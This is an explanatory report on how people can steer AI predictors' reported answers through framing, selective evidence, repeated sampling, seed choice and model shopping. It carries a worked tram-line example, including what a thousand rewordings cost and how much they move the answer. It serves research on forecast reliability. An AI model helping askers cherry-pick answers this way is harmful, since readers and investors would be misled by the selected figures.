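# Where the garden-of-forking-paths analogy breaks down for queries to AI predictors

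## Forking paths in a study and choices in a query

The garden of forking paths is a problem in statistics. A researcher with one dataset and one hypothesis can analyse the data in many reasonable ways. If the choice of analysis depends on the data, a statistically significant result is weaker evidence than it seems. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken took the name from a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges.

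People who query AI models have a similar freedom. They can reword the question, attach different background material, ask again or switch to another model, and then report only the answer that suits them. Several researchers have noted this similarity, mostly for language models that label or analyse data. Little published work deals with the narrower case of a model that only answers questions with probabilities or judgements, and whose developer committed publicly to a fixed version before anyone asked a question.

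### Four ways to run a test

The statistical argument is about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by the convention that American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) describes, researchers look for a value below 0.05. That article is the edited version of an essay by Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, which sets the problem out in a compact notation. There y stands for the data and T for the test statistic, the number on which the test rests. The letter φ covers the decisions an analyst makes along the way, such as whom to exclude, how to code the variables, what to control for and which comparison to focus on. The essay separates four procedures:

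1. A fixed test, T(y). Only one test statistic is in play, and the researcher applies it to the data.
2. A pre-chosen test, T(y;φ). Many tests were possible, but the researcher settled on φ, and registered it, before seeing the data.
3. A data-dependent test, T(y;φ(y)). The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one on different data, so φ is now a function of y.
4. Fishing, T(y;φ_best(y)). The researcher runs J tests, T(y;φ_j) for j = 1, …, J, and reports the best result.

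Gelman and Loken are concerned about tests whose choice depends on the data. Researchers who hear this criticism tend to take it as an accusation of fishing. They truthfully deny fishing, and assume this means they chose the test in advance.

In the essay's hypothetical example, a researcher gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test, worded around either health care or the military, and expects Democrats to do better in the health-care version and Republicans in the military one. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher might also find a significant difference between men and women without a significant effect in either group, or an effect only among men interviewed by a woman. Party identification is measured on a seven-point scale, so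 the researcher also has to decide who counts as a Democrat and what to do with independents. A researcher who sees a pattern among men in the data and then tests it has performed one test, with a good reason for it.

A simplified version shows how much this matters (the arithmetic is not Gelman and Loken's). Suppose the context has no effect. The researcher looks at men and women separately, notices which group shows the clearer difference, and tests only that group at the 5 per cent level. The result is significant whenever a test of either group would have been. For two independent groups of equal size, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent, almost twice the nominal 5 per cent, even though the researcher computed only one p-value.

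Counting the analyses is therefore not enough. The American Statistical Association had stated that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) agreed but added that one also has to know what the researchers would have done had the data been different. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a later exchange with an economics student, he called the problem "multiple potential testing".

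Two real studies, published in the same psychology journal in 2013, resemble the hypothetical. Both compared women at different points of the menstrual cycle, one on whether they wore red or pink and the other on how they intended to vote. The clothing study counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile phase and compared them with all other days. The voting study compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each found a statistically significant result using its own rule. Gelman and Loken accept the clothing team's statement that it did not fish for significance, but they still decline to take the p-values at face value.

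The standard remedy is preregistration, which turns φ(y) back into φ by fixing the whole protocol for data collection and analysis in advance. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) stress in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that this protection depends on the data not yet existing when the researcher commits. Gelman and Loken recount how Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a large, significant effect, then gathered a large new sample under a predetermined protocol. The new study had an estimated 99 per cent chance of confirming the effect, but it produced p = 0.59. Gelman and Loken also think preregistration is close to meaningless for much of their own work, which uses public election and opinion data they already know well. Gelman would rather researchers present all the relevant comparisons together, ideally combined in one multilevel model.

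### What a predictor is

From here on, a predictor is an AI model that people use to get probabilities or judgements in answer to questions, not to take actions. A query is one complete input (the question, its wording, any evidence supplied and the settings) together with the model's answer. The asker is whoever queries the model and decides what to report. The reader sees only the report and has to decide what to believe.

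General-purpose language models already make such predictions. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, tests thirteen configurations of current models on outcomes hidden until the prediction is made. But these models were first trained for a different target. They produce probabilities internally, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that these measure how likely a given continuation of a text is, not whether a claim in the text is true. So someone who wants the chance of rain usually asks for it in words, and the model writes a number the same way it writes any other text.

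LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a predictor for which the probability of truth is the training target. Its proposed Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a number, 0.05 in LawZero's illustration. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version. A query is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement in question and x the context to assume. The Predictor returns Q(y | x), an approximation to

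P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

The right-hand side is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior P_0 (a distribution of belief over possible models of the world) on a fixed dataset D_n of n records. The records distinguish facts from claims. A direct measurement is entered as a fact, while a sentence from a Flat Earth website is entered only as the fact that the website published it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the content is true. Training never rewards Q for the effects its answers have on the world, which is what "disinterested" means in the title.

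So far this is a design. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power for training and evaluating its core components, and according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The design is still worth comparing with today's language models because it is the ambitious case. If an asker could steer even a predictor with no stake in its answers, the predictor's motives would not be the cause. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether an asker could do this, since they address misalignment inside the Predictor and set aside misuse by people who deploy an honest one.

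### What commitment fixes and what it leaves to the asker

A committed model is a predictor whose developer publicly fixed its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it answers), and its explicit prior if it has one, before anyone asked the question. Bengio and colleagues mention that somebody might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself leans towards a harmful result, but they put this problem outside their scope. Commitment prevents anyone from changing the model to suit a later question, though it doesn't prove that the prior is neutral.

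In the Scientist AI framework, P_n(y | x) has one value given the prior, the data and the query (provided the context has positive probability). The developer's commitment fixes a function from queries to answers, but the asker still chooses the query. Here, "steering after commitment" means changing the reported answer of a committed model by choosing queries or models, without changing any model. There are four ways to do it. Suppose a construction firm wants to tell its investors that a tram line will probably open by the end of 2028.

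The firm can change a question's framing, meaning its wording and answer format, without changing what it asks. It can ask whether the line will open by the end of 2028, or ask whether it will miss that date and subtract the probability from one. It can also request either a percentage or odds. An ideal reasoner would give matching answers, but present language models often don't. In the Scientist AI design, each wording is a separate string with its own variable, and the definitions don't require the probabilities to agree. Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor with enough data and computation will give paraphrases matching probabilities, and they list paraphrase and translation tests among the checks for any concrete implementation.

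Choosing which evidence to supply is different, because the answer *should* change with the evidence. The firm can attach the contractor's schedule and leave out the report about groundwater under the depot, which in the notation changes x but not y. A predictor that ignored the schedule would be a bad one. The firm gets a correct answer, but to a question that includes only one side of the evidence.

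Repeated sampling can produce different answers without any change to the input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much, so the same query may return 60 per cent on one run and 70 per cent on the next. The Scientist AI Predictor might show a milder form of this variation. Its slower mode averages over a small set of sampled intermediate statements, and two runs could draw different sets.

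Finally, the firm can quote the most optimistic of several committed models. Every developer has kept its commitment, so a reader who checks the quoted model's weights against the published ones will find nothing wrong.

A hidden query is one that the asker made but did not report. Askers who steer the predictor's answer through framing, sampling or choice of model will often leave hidden queries, but those who steer it with one-sided evidence can do so without making any.

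Researchers in neighbouring fields have listed similar choices. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, study language models that label texts for social scientists. The configurations they count as reasonable vary in the model, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the rule for turning output into labels. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, study models that stand in for survey respondents, and add the persona the model is told to adopt and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Card, in *Language Model Hacking*, suspects that this garden is "much vaster and more tortuous" than the original, since almost any plausible-sounding prompt will do.

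### The four procedures, carried over to queries

Gelman and Loken wrote about data analysis, and this report extends their framework and notation to predictors. Let h be the substance of the question, such as whether the tram line will open by the end of 2028. Let φ now stand for the asker's choices of framing, evidence, settings and model, and let A(h;φ) be the predictor's answer.

The counterpart of a fixed test is a standard query, A(h). Someone else has chosen the model, the wording, the evidence and the number of runs, so the asker has nothing left to decide. A benchmark with a set input format comes close to this, unlike ordinary questions about tram lines.

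For a query, the equivalent of a pre-chosen test is A(h;φ) with φ on public record before the asker has seen any answer. This order is hard to ensure. An experimenter can register a plan before the data exist, but a committed model already exists, and as Thomas and colleagues observe of released language models generally, anyone can run it at once and as often as they like. A predictor that is open for questions therefore resembles the public election data that made Gelman and Loken doubt preregistration in their own field.

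The data-dependent test is the hardest to carry over, because it is not obvious what corresponds to y. In a study, the researcher sees the data first and computes the test from those same data. An asker who has not yet queried the model has no answer to look at. The closest match is in the choice of evidence to supply. Let e be the documents the asker has. The asker reads them, judges in good faith that the schedule is relevant and that the groundwater report is out of date, and sends one query, A(h;φ(e)). With different documents, the asker would have made a different selection, even though, as in the mathematics example, there is only one query and the asker hides nothing.

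An asker can let answers influence the framing of a question in good faith, but this usually takes at least two queries. Suppose the asker gets 35 per cent, finds this odd, and on rereading the question notices that "open" could mean open along the whole route. The asker corrects the wording, gets 60 per cent, and reports that as the first proper answer. The correction may be a real improvement, but the asker would not have reread the question if the first answer had been 60 per cent. The choice of wording therefore depended on an earlier query that is now hidden. (An asker who has used a model for months and knows which phrasings produce high numbers could need only one query.) Gelman and Loken's researcher can show that no other analysis exists, whereas the asker who reworded the question has discarded an answer, even if it never felt that way.

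Fishing carries over to queries almost unchanged. The asker obtains A(h;φ_j) for j = 1, …, J and reports the answer they like. The only difference is what counts as best, which in a study is normally the most significant result, while an asker may want a high, low or reassuringly moderate probability. Baumann and colleagues define the *risk* of a wrong conclusion as the chance of getting one from a configuration picked at random among the reasonable ones. They call a particular wrong conclusion *feasible* if at least one reasonable configuration produces it. Risk describes the honest user's situation, and feasibility the manipulative user's. Both definitions require a true result for comparison, which neither the asker nor the reader has for an event that has not happened yet. Only the bare form of feasibility carries over to forecasts, namely whether some reasonable φ yields the number the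 asker wants.

Data-dependent choice and fishing can be hard to tell apart in practice, as an experiment with AI data analysts shows. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, for instance that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the same data rigorously, and did not tell them to aim for a result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap widened over later rounds, because each agent used what it had seen to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents picked what to report. By Gelman and Loken's definitions this is fishing, because each agent ran many analyses and reported one. Yet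 the logged reasoning reads like ordinary good practice. For example, one agent took a negative estimate as a finding, while another took nearly the same estimate as a sign of confounding that called for further controls. These agents were analysts, not predictors, so the experiment's numbers do not carry over to queries, but an asker who rewords a question until it seems properly put is doing something very similar.

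### "Prompt-hacking"

Kosch and Feger (2025) state the analogy most directly in *Prompt-Hacking*, a short opinion paper for researchers in human–computer interaction. P-hacking means adjusting data or analysis until the p-value falls below the threshold. They describe prompt-hacking as adjusting prompts until a language model gives the output one wants. They also coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes), after "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). The "known outcome" in PARKing is the conclusion the researcher already favours.

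They get a good deal right. They allow that the practice may be subconscious, which keeps their argument close to Gelman and Loken's. Drawing on the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, they point out that a typical report omits the number and history of the prompts that failed, and any test of whether small changes of wording alter the result. They therefore recommend that researchers preregister prompts, record how the final prompt came about and name the exact model version, and that archives make room for all of this information.

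The differences they see between the two practices are less convincing for committed models. One is that outsiders can uncover p-hacking by reproducible means, while a language model's output varies from run to run. But if a committed model stays available, anybody can repeat a query many times and measure that variation. A more awkward possibility is that a selected answer reproduces perfectly well, so repeating the query doesn't reveal the selection. The other difference they see is that statistical techniques are neutral tools and language models are not. That may be so, but a biased model misleads an honest asker too. Steering relies on variation among a model's answers, so an asker could still choose among the varying answers of a predictor with no bias on average.

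Kosch and Feger's advice for most data analysis is "just don't do it". This makes sense where an established method is available. There may be no such method for predicting when a tram line will open, and people will ask the model anyway.

How much of the statisticians' reasoning applies to queries depends on four things. The first is the source of the variation that lets someone select a favorable result, which is largely chance in the data for a study and largely the predictor's response to its input for a query. The second is how much effort another try takes. The third is what a reader can infer from a single reported answer without knowing how many queries were made. The fourth is what record, if any, a hidden query leaves.

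## Why a selected answer can survive replication

Researchers can check a published result by rerunning the same analysis on the same data or by running it on new data. A p-hacked finding passes the first check because nothing has changed. It tends to fail the second because the researcher chose an analysis that suited chance patterns in the original data, and new data will have different ones. For example, Nosek and his colleagues found an effect that disappeared when they collected a second sample.

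A committed model allows only the first kind of check. If the model gave a high answer because of how a question was worded, it will do so again for anyone who uses that wording. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical researcher who wants to show that an intervention makes people eat less, and who uses a language model to judge the participants' food diaries. The first prompt shows no effect, so the researcher changes the instructions, the output format and the temperature until one configuration does. A sceptical reader who runs the reported configuration on the reported model may get much the same output and mistake this for confirmation.

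Some selected findings in ordinary studies also replicate. For example, a researcher who leaves an important confounder out of a regression will get the same wrong estimate from any new sample drawn in the same way. But selected answers to queries normally replicate. Of the four ways to steer a committed model, only repeated sampling behaves like p-hacking.

### Asking the same thing again

Suppose the construction firm sends the same query about the tram line five times, gets 58, 61, 64, 66 and 71 per cent, and reports 71. A reader who sends the query again should expect something near the average, 64, because the best run's luck does not carry over. A new run therefore tests the reported figure as new data would. The firm can get around this with software that lets the user set the seed, a number that determines the random draws. If it publishes its luckiest seed along with the query, it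 can make every rerun return 71. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, a study of how language models revise probabilities, left little room for choosing seeds in the models that ran locally, because a fixed formula computed each call's seed from the name of the query and the number of the attempt.

Choosing a framing works differently. An answer can be treated as the sum of three parts,

A = μ + f + ε,

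where μ is the model's average answer over all reasonable framings of the question, f is the shift that comes from this particular framing, and ε is the luck of the run. The typical size of f is one measure of the model's answer spread, which means how far a fixed model's answers vary across reasonable framings of the same question. An asker who tries several framings once each and reports the highest answer selects on f and ε together. A rerun draws a new ε but keeps the old f. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_f and σ_ε, the share of the reported answer's lead over μ that remains after a rerun is, on average,

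σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_ε²).

The textbook formula for regression to the mean gives the share of a selected answer's lead over the model's average that should survive a rerun with the same framing. Suppose framing typically moves the answer by 8 points and luck by 4. The share is then 64/(64 + 16), or 80 per cent, so an asker who reports 70 per cent when the model's average is 55 can expect a rerun to give about 67. Trying more framings makes the lead larger but does not change the share.

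In one experiment that measured both, framing changed models' recommendations far more often than random variation did. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on decisions with a known chance of success. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success and the other gave the chance of failure, and each version ran three times. Recommendations differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons between runs of the same version, against 34.3 per cent between runs of opposite versions. A recommendation obtained with one framing therefore came back about 93 per cent of the time when the same prompt ran again. The models ran at temperature 0, which minimises random variation. The 93 per cent is also an average over all recommendations, so one that an asker picked because it was unusual might be less stable.

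Selected evidence survives a rerun because a reader who repeats the query has to include the documents that the firm attached, and the answer will depend on them as it did before.

An answer selected by choosing among models also survives replication if the reader queries the model the firm quoted. Only a reader who tries other models will see how unusual the answer is. Thomas and colleagues measured how often a false result disappears when the model changes. They ran 11 configurations, some with biasing instructions, on 20 models and two labelling tasks with known answers. In one task, the models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated (presumably none). In the other, they compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, where the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect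 on one model, the team checked for it on the next model released. The effect failed to reappear in 73.9 per cent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 per cent for the diaries.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a false effect was low. A configuration counted as producing one if the model picked the second day in at least 53 per cent of about 100 pairs. Coin flips would reach that threshold 31 per cent of the time, so they would fail to reach it on the next model 69 per cent of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold to catch small shifts, and they also report results for others. The review task doesn't have this problem, because a model that labelled correctly would call none of the reviews AI-generated. Repeating a query on a different model therefore provides some of the check that new data provide for a study. But Thomas and colleagues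 knew the right answers, whereas nobody can yet tell which model is wrong when two disagree about a tram line.

Whether the line opens on time provides some new data, but it comes late, and one event is weak evidence about a probability. If the model's average answer was 55 per cent and the firm reported 70, a missed deadline had a probability of 45 per cent under the first figure and 30 per cent under the second, so it would favour the unselected 55 per cent by only 1.5 to 1.

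### What coherence would rule out

A predictor is coherent if its answers obey the laws of probability. Logically equivalent statements then get equal probabilities, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Nobody could change such a predictor's answer by rewording the question, so f would always be zero.

When a predictor's answers are inconsistent, the size of the inconsistency shows how much room the asker has to choose between them. Suppose a firm asks a model about a tram line. The model gives a 60 per cent chance that the line will open by the end of 2028 and, in a separate query, a 55 per cent chance that it won't. These add up to 115 per cent. The firm can report 60 per cent from the first answer or 45 per cent from the second, and the 15-point gap equals the excess over 100.

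Even if a predictor is coherent, the asker can choose which question to ask it. "The tram line will open by the end of 2028" could mean that passengers can ride the whole route, or that they can ride at least one section. The first implies the second, so a coherent predictor must give the second at least as high a probability. It might give 33 per cent for the whole route and 60 per cent for a section, and both answers can be right. The firm asks about a section and tells its investors that an AI model gives the line a 60 per cent chance of opening on time. A rerun would return 60 per cent again, and a paraphrase test would find nothing wrong because the two questions have different meanings. Seeing the exact question would protect readers from being misled.

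In practice, it can be hard to tell a new framing of a question from a new question. If the query leaves "open" undefined, a coherent predictor has to spread its probability over the possible meanings, so any clarification may change the answer for a good reason.

### Choosing among true documents

Even a perfectly coherent predictor with an exact question responds to the evidence it gets. Suppose that it gives the whole line a 50 per cent chance of opening on time before it sees any documents, which is odds of 1 to 1. The firm has four genuine documents on file. Each has a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the document's contents are if the line will open on time than if it will not:

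- the contractor's schedule, 2
- a note that the trams arrived early, 1.5
- the report on groundwater under the depot, 1/3
- a letter about a shortage of drivers, 1/2

If the documents are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each document supplied.

| Documents supplied | Odds of opening on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
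| Schedule and delivery note | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Groundwater report and drivers' letter | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| All four | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The firm can select from its four documents in sixteen ways, and the answers range from 14 to 75 per cent. Each is the correct probability given what the query contained. If the firm supplies the schedule and the delivery note, every paraphrase of the question will return 75 per cent, the negated question will return 25, and a rerun next year will return the same. The firm has not lied, but a reader who sees the whole query will not learn from it that two other documents were left out. The probability would fall if the firm added that it had picked the documents to make a good impression, but the firm decides what the context includes.

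The predictor's training data limits this kind of steering. In the Scientist AI formula, the posterior depends on the training data D_n as well as the context x. If the groundwater report is public and was part of D_n, leaving it out of the query changes nothing, because the posterior already reflects it. The firm can hide only evidence that was not in the training data, which means private documents and anything that appeared after the developer fixed the model. Committing to a fixed model therefore has a drawback that grows with time, because more of the relevant evidence has to come from the asker as the model ages.

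### False positives from labelling models

The largest test of what selection can achieve with real models concerns labels rather than forecasts. Baumann and colleagues had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from published social science research. The models ranged in size from 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, each task had five to seven prompts, and the temperature was 0. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses that a social scientist might have, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each test compared how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. The team ran it with human labels, which they treated as the truth, and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt.

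For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the wrong direction in 68.3 per cent. Requiring a little more agreement hardly helps if the researcher can still choose which results to show. For 88.6 per cent of the null hypotheses, two prompts for the same model both gave a false positive.

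Yet Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering choices account for less than 1 per cent of the explained variance in accidental error. That figure comes from a regression on 1.4 million tests, which predicts whether each one reached a wrong conclusion. The regression explains 15.4 per cent of the variance, and its two prompt variables account for about 0.1 per cent of that explained part. They record whether the prompt included worked examples and whether its instructions were brief or detailed. No variable records the individual paraphrase, so any effect it has must appear either in the labels' accuracy, which the regression counts separately, or in the 84.6 per cent of variance left unexplained. Wording does affect accuracy, since the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 percentage points on average.

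Even adding a variable for each paraphrase could miss the problem. Suppose a researcher can use either of two prompts to test ten hypotheses, none of which has a true effect. Prompt A gives a false positive on the first five hypotheses and prompt B on the other five. Each prompt is wrong half the time, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance in errors. But a researcher who can pick the prompt after seeing the results can get a false positive on all ten. An average over many hypotheses describes the risk for an honest user, and it can stay the same while a manipulative user gains more options.

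The 94.4 per cent also includes the freedom to choose any of the 18 models. With only the seven best, false positives were attainable for 69.7 per cent of null hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues give no figure for a single fixed model, which would be the closest match to a committed one, but their other results set limits on it for GPT-4o. A randomly picked prompt gave a false positive with GPT-4o in 26.3 per cent of cases on average. Someone who can choose the prompt can get a false positive at least that often, but no more often than someone who can also choose among the seven best models, which include GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4o alone must therefore lie between 26 and 70 per cent.

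These percentages do not carry over to a single forecast. In a test on thousands of texts, even a slight bias in the labels can be statistically significant. With 5,000 texts in each group and a label that fits about half of them, a gap of two percentage points is enough for p < 0.05. But a framing that moved a tram forecast by two points would be of little use to the firm. The models are also several generations old, and larger models did better. A random choice of prompt led to a wrong conclusion about half the time with the smallest models and 31 per cent of the time with the best, though the gains shrank as the models grew.

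### Rewordings that should make no difference

Several studies from 2026 look at individual answers, which is closer to the situation of someone who queries a predictor. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some paraphrases of political statements flipped a model's answer. Larger models were more stable but still susceptible.

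The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 240 invented decisions in health care, finance, education and careers, and law. An 80 per cent chance of success means the same as a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding, so the choice of wording should not affect the advice. Switching the wording changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 21.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B, the lowest of the seven, 33.4 per cent for GPT-5, and 63.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, the highest.

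Most often, a model that was uncertain when it read about the chance of success said no when it read about the chance of failure. An asker can therefore use this framing to turn a "maybe" into a "no", but seldom a "yes" into a "no", since direct reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63 per cent of all cases. Because the direction is predictable, an asker who knows about the effect needs only one query. In a three-model test, stating both probabilities side by side reduced the share of cases in which the recommendation changed from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as when an identical prompt was repeated. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8 per cent.

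Asking a model about a statement and its negation tests directly whether its answers are coherent. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate query, with "He should not rob the store". If a respondent has to pick a side and is coherent, its rates of agreement with the two statements should add up to 1. For four small open-weight models the sum fell short by 0.54, because they agreed with only about a quarter of the statements in either form. Commercial models from US companies had an average shortfall of only 0.08. But as with the two prompts, the average hides large variation between dilemmas. In the robbery dilemma these models agreed 40 per cent of the time that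 the man should rob the store, and only 2 per cent of the time that he should not.

The real shifts are probably smaller than these raw rates suggest. The main problem is the forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing. Of 102 responses that it counted as endorsing the action, human coders judged that 39 did not, mostly because the model's explanation argued against the action. "Should" and "should not" are also not exact opposites, since someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both, but the coders found that view in only one of 198 responses. The shifts do not seem to be due to chance, because sensitivity to framing did not fall when Elkins and Chun set the temperature to 0. An asker who exploited that sensitivity could therefore expect the answer to hold up on a rerun.

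The answer format also affects the forecast. Jhang asked for the probability of everyday statements either as a single number or as five weighted estimates, which were then averaged using their weights. A coherent predictor would give the same result both ways. When OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol gave a single number, 25.2 per cent of its answers were at most 5 per cent or at least 95 per cent. With five estimates, the share was 14.4 per cent. For the small open model OLMo-2, it fell from 42.0 to 4.9 per cent, and it fell in all 15 setups that Jhang tested. An asker who wants a forecast that looks almost certain is therefore more likely to get one by requesting a single number than by requesting five estimates.

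The asker can also choose whether to report the estimate with the largest weight, the weighted average of all five estimates, or their plain average. In 14 of the 15 setups, the model appeared to respond most strongly to new evidence when judged by the estimate with the largest weight, and least strongly when judged by the plain average. The asker can make this choice after the model has answered, like the choice of analysis in a study, without a second query.

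### Rewordings that change the evidence

Some small changes of wording *should* change the answer. Jhang mainly compared two ways of introducing the same new information, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". Each item had a situation, a statement about it, one new sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. In Jhang's opening example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so after news of a water-splashing festival nearby. The models gave probabilities with and without the new sentence, in separate queries.

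The average answer moved in the right direction in all 15 setups, by 16 to 29 points, when the new sentence was presented as something "you learned". Presenting it as something "someone said" reduced the movement in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. With gpt-6.1-sol, a sentence that counted against the statement lowered the statement's probability by 24.7 points with the first wording and 16.5 with the second.

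A coherent predictor would normally distinguish between a claim someone reported and a claim stated as fact, because a report from an unnamed person is weaker evidence than an established fact. The Scientist AI design builds the same distinction into its training data. A gap between the two answers is therefore not a sign of incoherence, and anyone who tests a model by rewording a query has to separate such pairs from true paraphrases. An asker can still exploit the difference. If the contractor has told the firm that the tunnel is finished, and the firm's query states this as fact, the change looks like light editing, but it alters x in the formula. The model then answers correctly from a premise that nobody has checked.

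Jhang could not establish whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, since the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. With "someone said", the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from 16.3 to 22.1 per cent for OLMo-2 and from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol. A doubtful source justifies giving evidence less weight but rarely counting it for the other side, so some of the change was not discounting. Present models mix a sensible response to weaker evidence with plain instability, and the size of the gap between two answers is not enough to tell how much of each it contains.

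## What changes when another try costs almost nothing

Gelman and Loken saw no reason to think that researchers regularly run test after test until one comes out significant. They came to regret using the word "fishing" because it suggests someone throwing a line into the lake again and again.

Once the data are in, a researcher can run another regression in seconds. But the researcher has to think of each new analysis and be able to defend it, and knows that colleagues would disapprove of running fifty tests to publish one. Rewording a question to a language model is less stigmatized, since people do it all the time, and software can do it for them. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which uses models in place of human subjects in economics experiments, warns that researchers can easily try many prompts and report only the favourable results. As a robustness check,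 it reran one experiment at different temperatures and with prompts translated into other languages and back. Someone could use the same translation method to produce hundreds of rewordings and then report only one.

People can also pick the best of many tries without meaning to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so software can compare their meanings. Most published scores on a standard benchmark were higher than the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. But some of the gap may be legitimate, because a model can do better with the instruction its developer intended for it.

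### The best of n answers

For ordinary tests, the usual measure of the damage is the chance of at least one false positive. If a researcher runs K independent tests at significance level α, and none of the effects is real, that chance is

1 − (1 − α)^K.

If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level is 23 per cent for 5 tests, 64 per cent for 20 and 99.4 per cent for 100.

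An asker who wants a high probability cares about the highest answer they can get. Suppose the construction firm wants to promise its investors an earlier opening, by the end of 2027, and the model's typical answer to that question is 0.20. The calculation is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because no shift in log-odds can push a probability below 0 or above 1. An answer of 0.20 has log-odds of −1.39. Assume that the log-odds from different framings follow a bell curve around this value with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of framings give answers between 0.13 and 0.29. The values 0.20 and 0.5 are illustrative, and the example ignores random variation between runs of the same framing.

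If the firm tries n independent framings, the expected log-odds of the highest answer are

−1.39 + σ·m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The chance that all n draws fall below x is F(x)^n, where F(x) is the chance for one draw, and m_n is the mean of that distribution.) For 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, m_n is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. Ten tries therefore take the firm to −1.39 + 0.5 × 1.54 = −0.62, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35.

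| Tries | Expected best answer | Chance that at least one answer reaches 0.50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.3% | 0.7 cents |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3% | 7 cents |
| 100 | 0.47 | 24% | 70 cents |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 94% | $7 |

The false-positive formula gives the chances of reaching 0.50 if α is replaced by 0.28 per cent, the chance that a single framing gets there. In a study, the researcher sets α, and a valid test keeps the false-positive rate at or below it. Nobody sets the corresponding chance for a query, because it depends on the spread of the model's answers.

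The costs follow from the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, so a query with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 0.7 cents. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much, or $28 for a thousand tries. A model that reasons at length before answering might use ten times the output, and a thousand tries with Sol would then cost $52. Long attachments add less than their length suggests, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text it has kept from a recent query, and a firm that rewords only the question sends the same documents every time. None of these sums would deter a company looking for investors.

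### Why a thousand tries may count for far fewer

This calculation assumes that the framings shift the answer independently, but similar wordings will often shift it in similar ways. If "Will the line open by the end of 2027?" gets a low answer, "Is the line going to open by the end of 2027?" probably will too. When the shifts of any two framings have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain shrinks to σ·√(1 − ρ)·m_n. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred framings get the firm to 0.38 instead of 0.47, about as far as 16 independent ones would. The firm would therefore gain more from varying the answer format or the order of the documents than from swapping synonyms.

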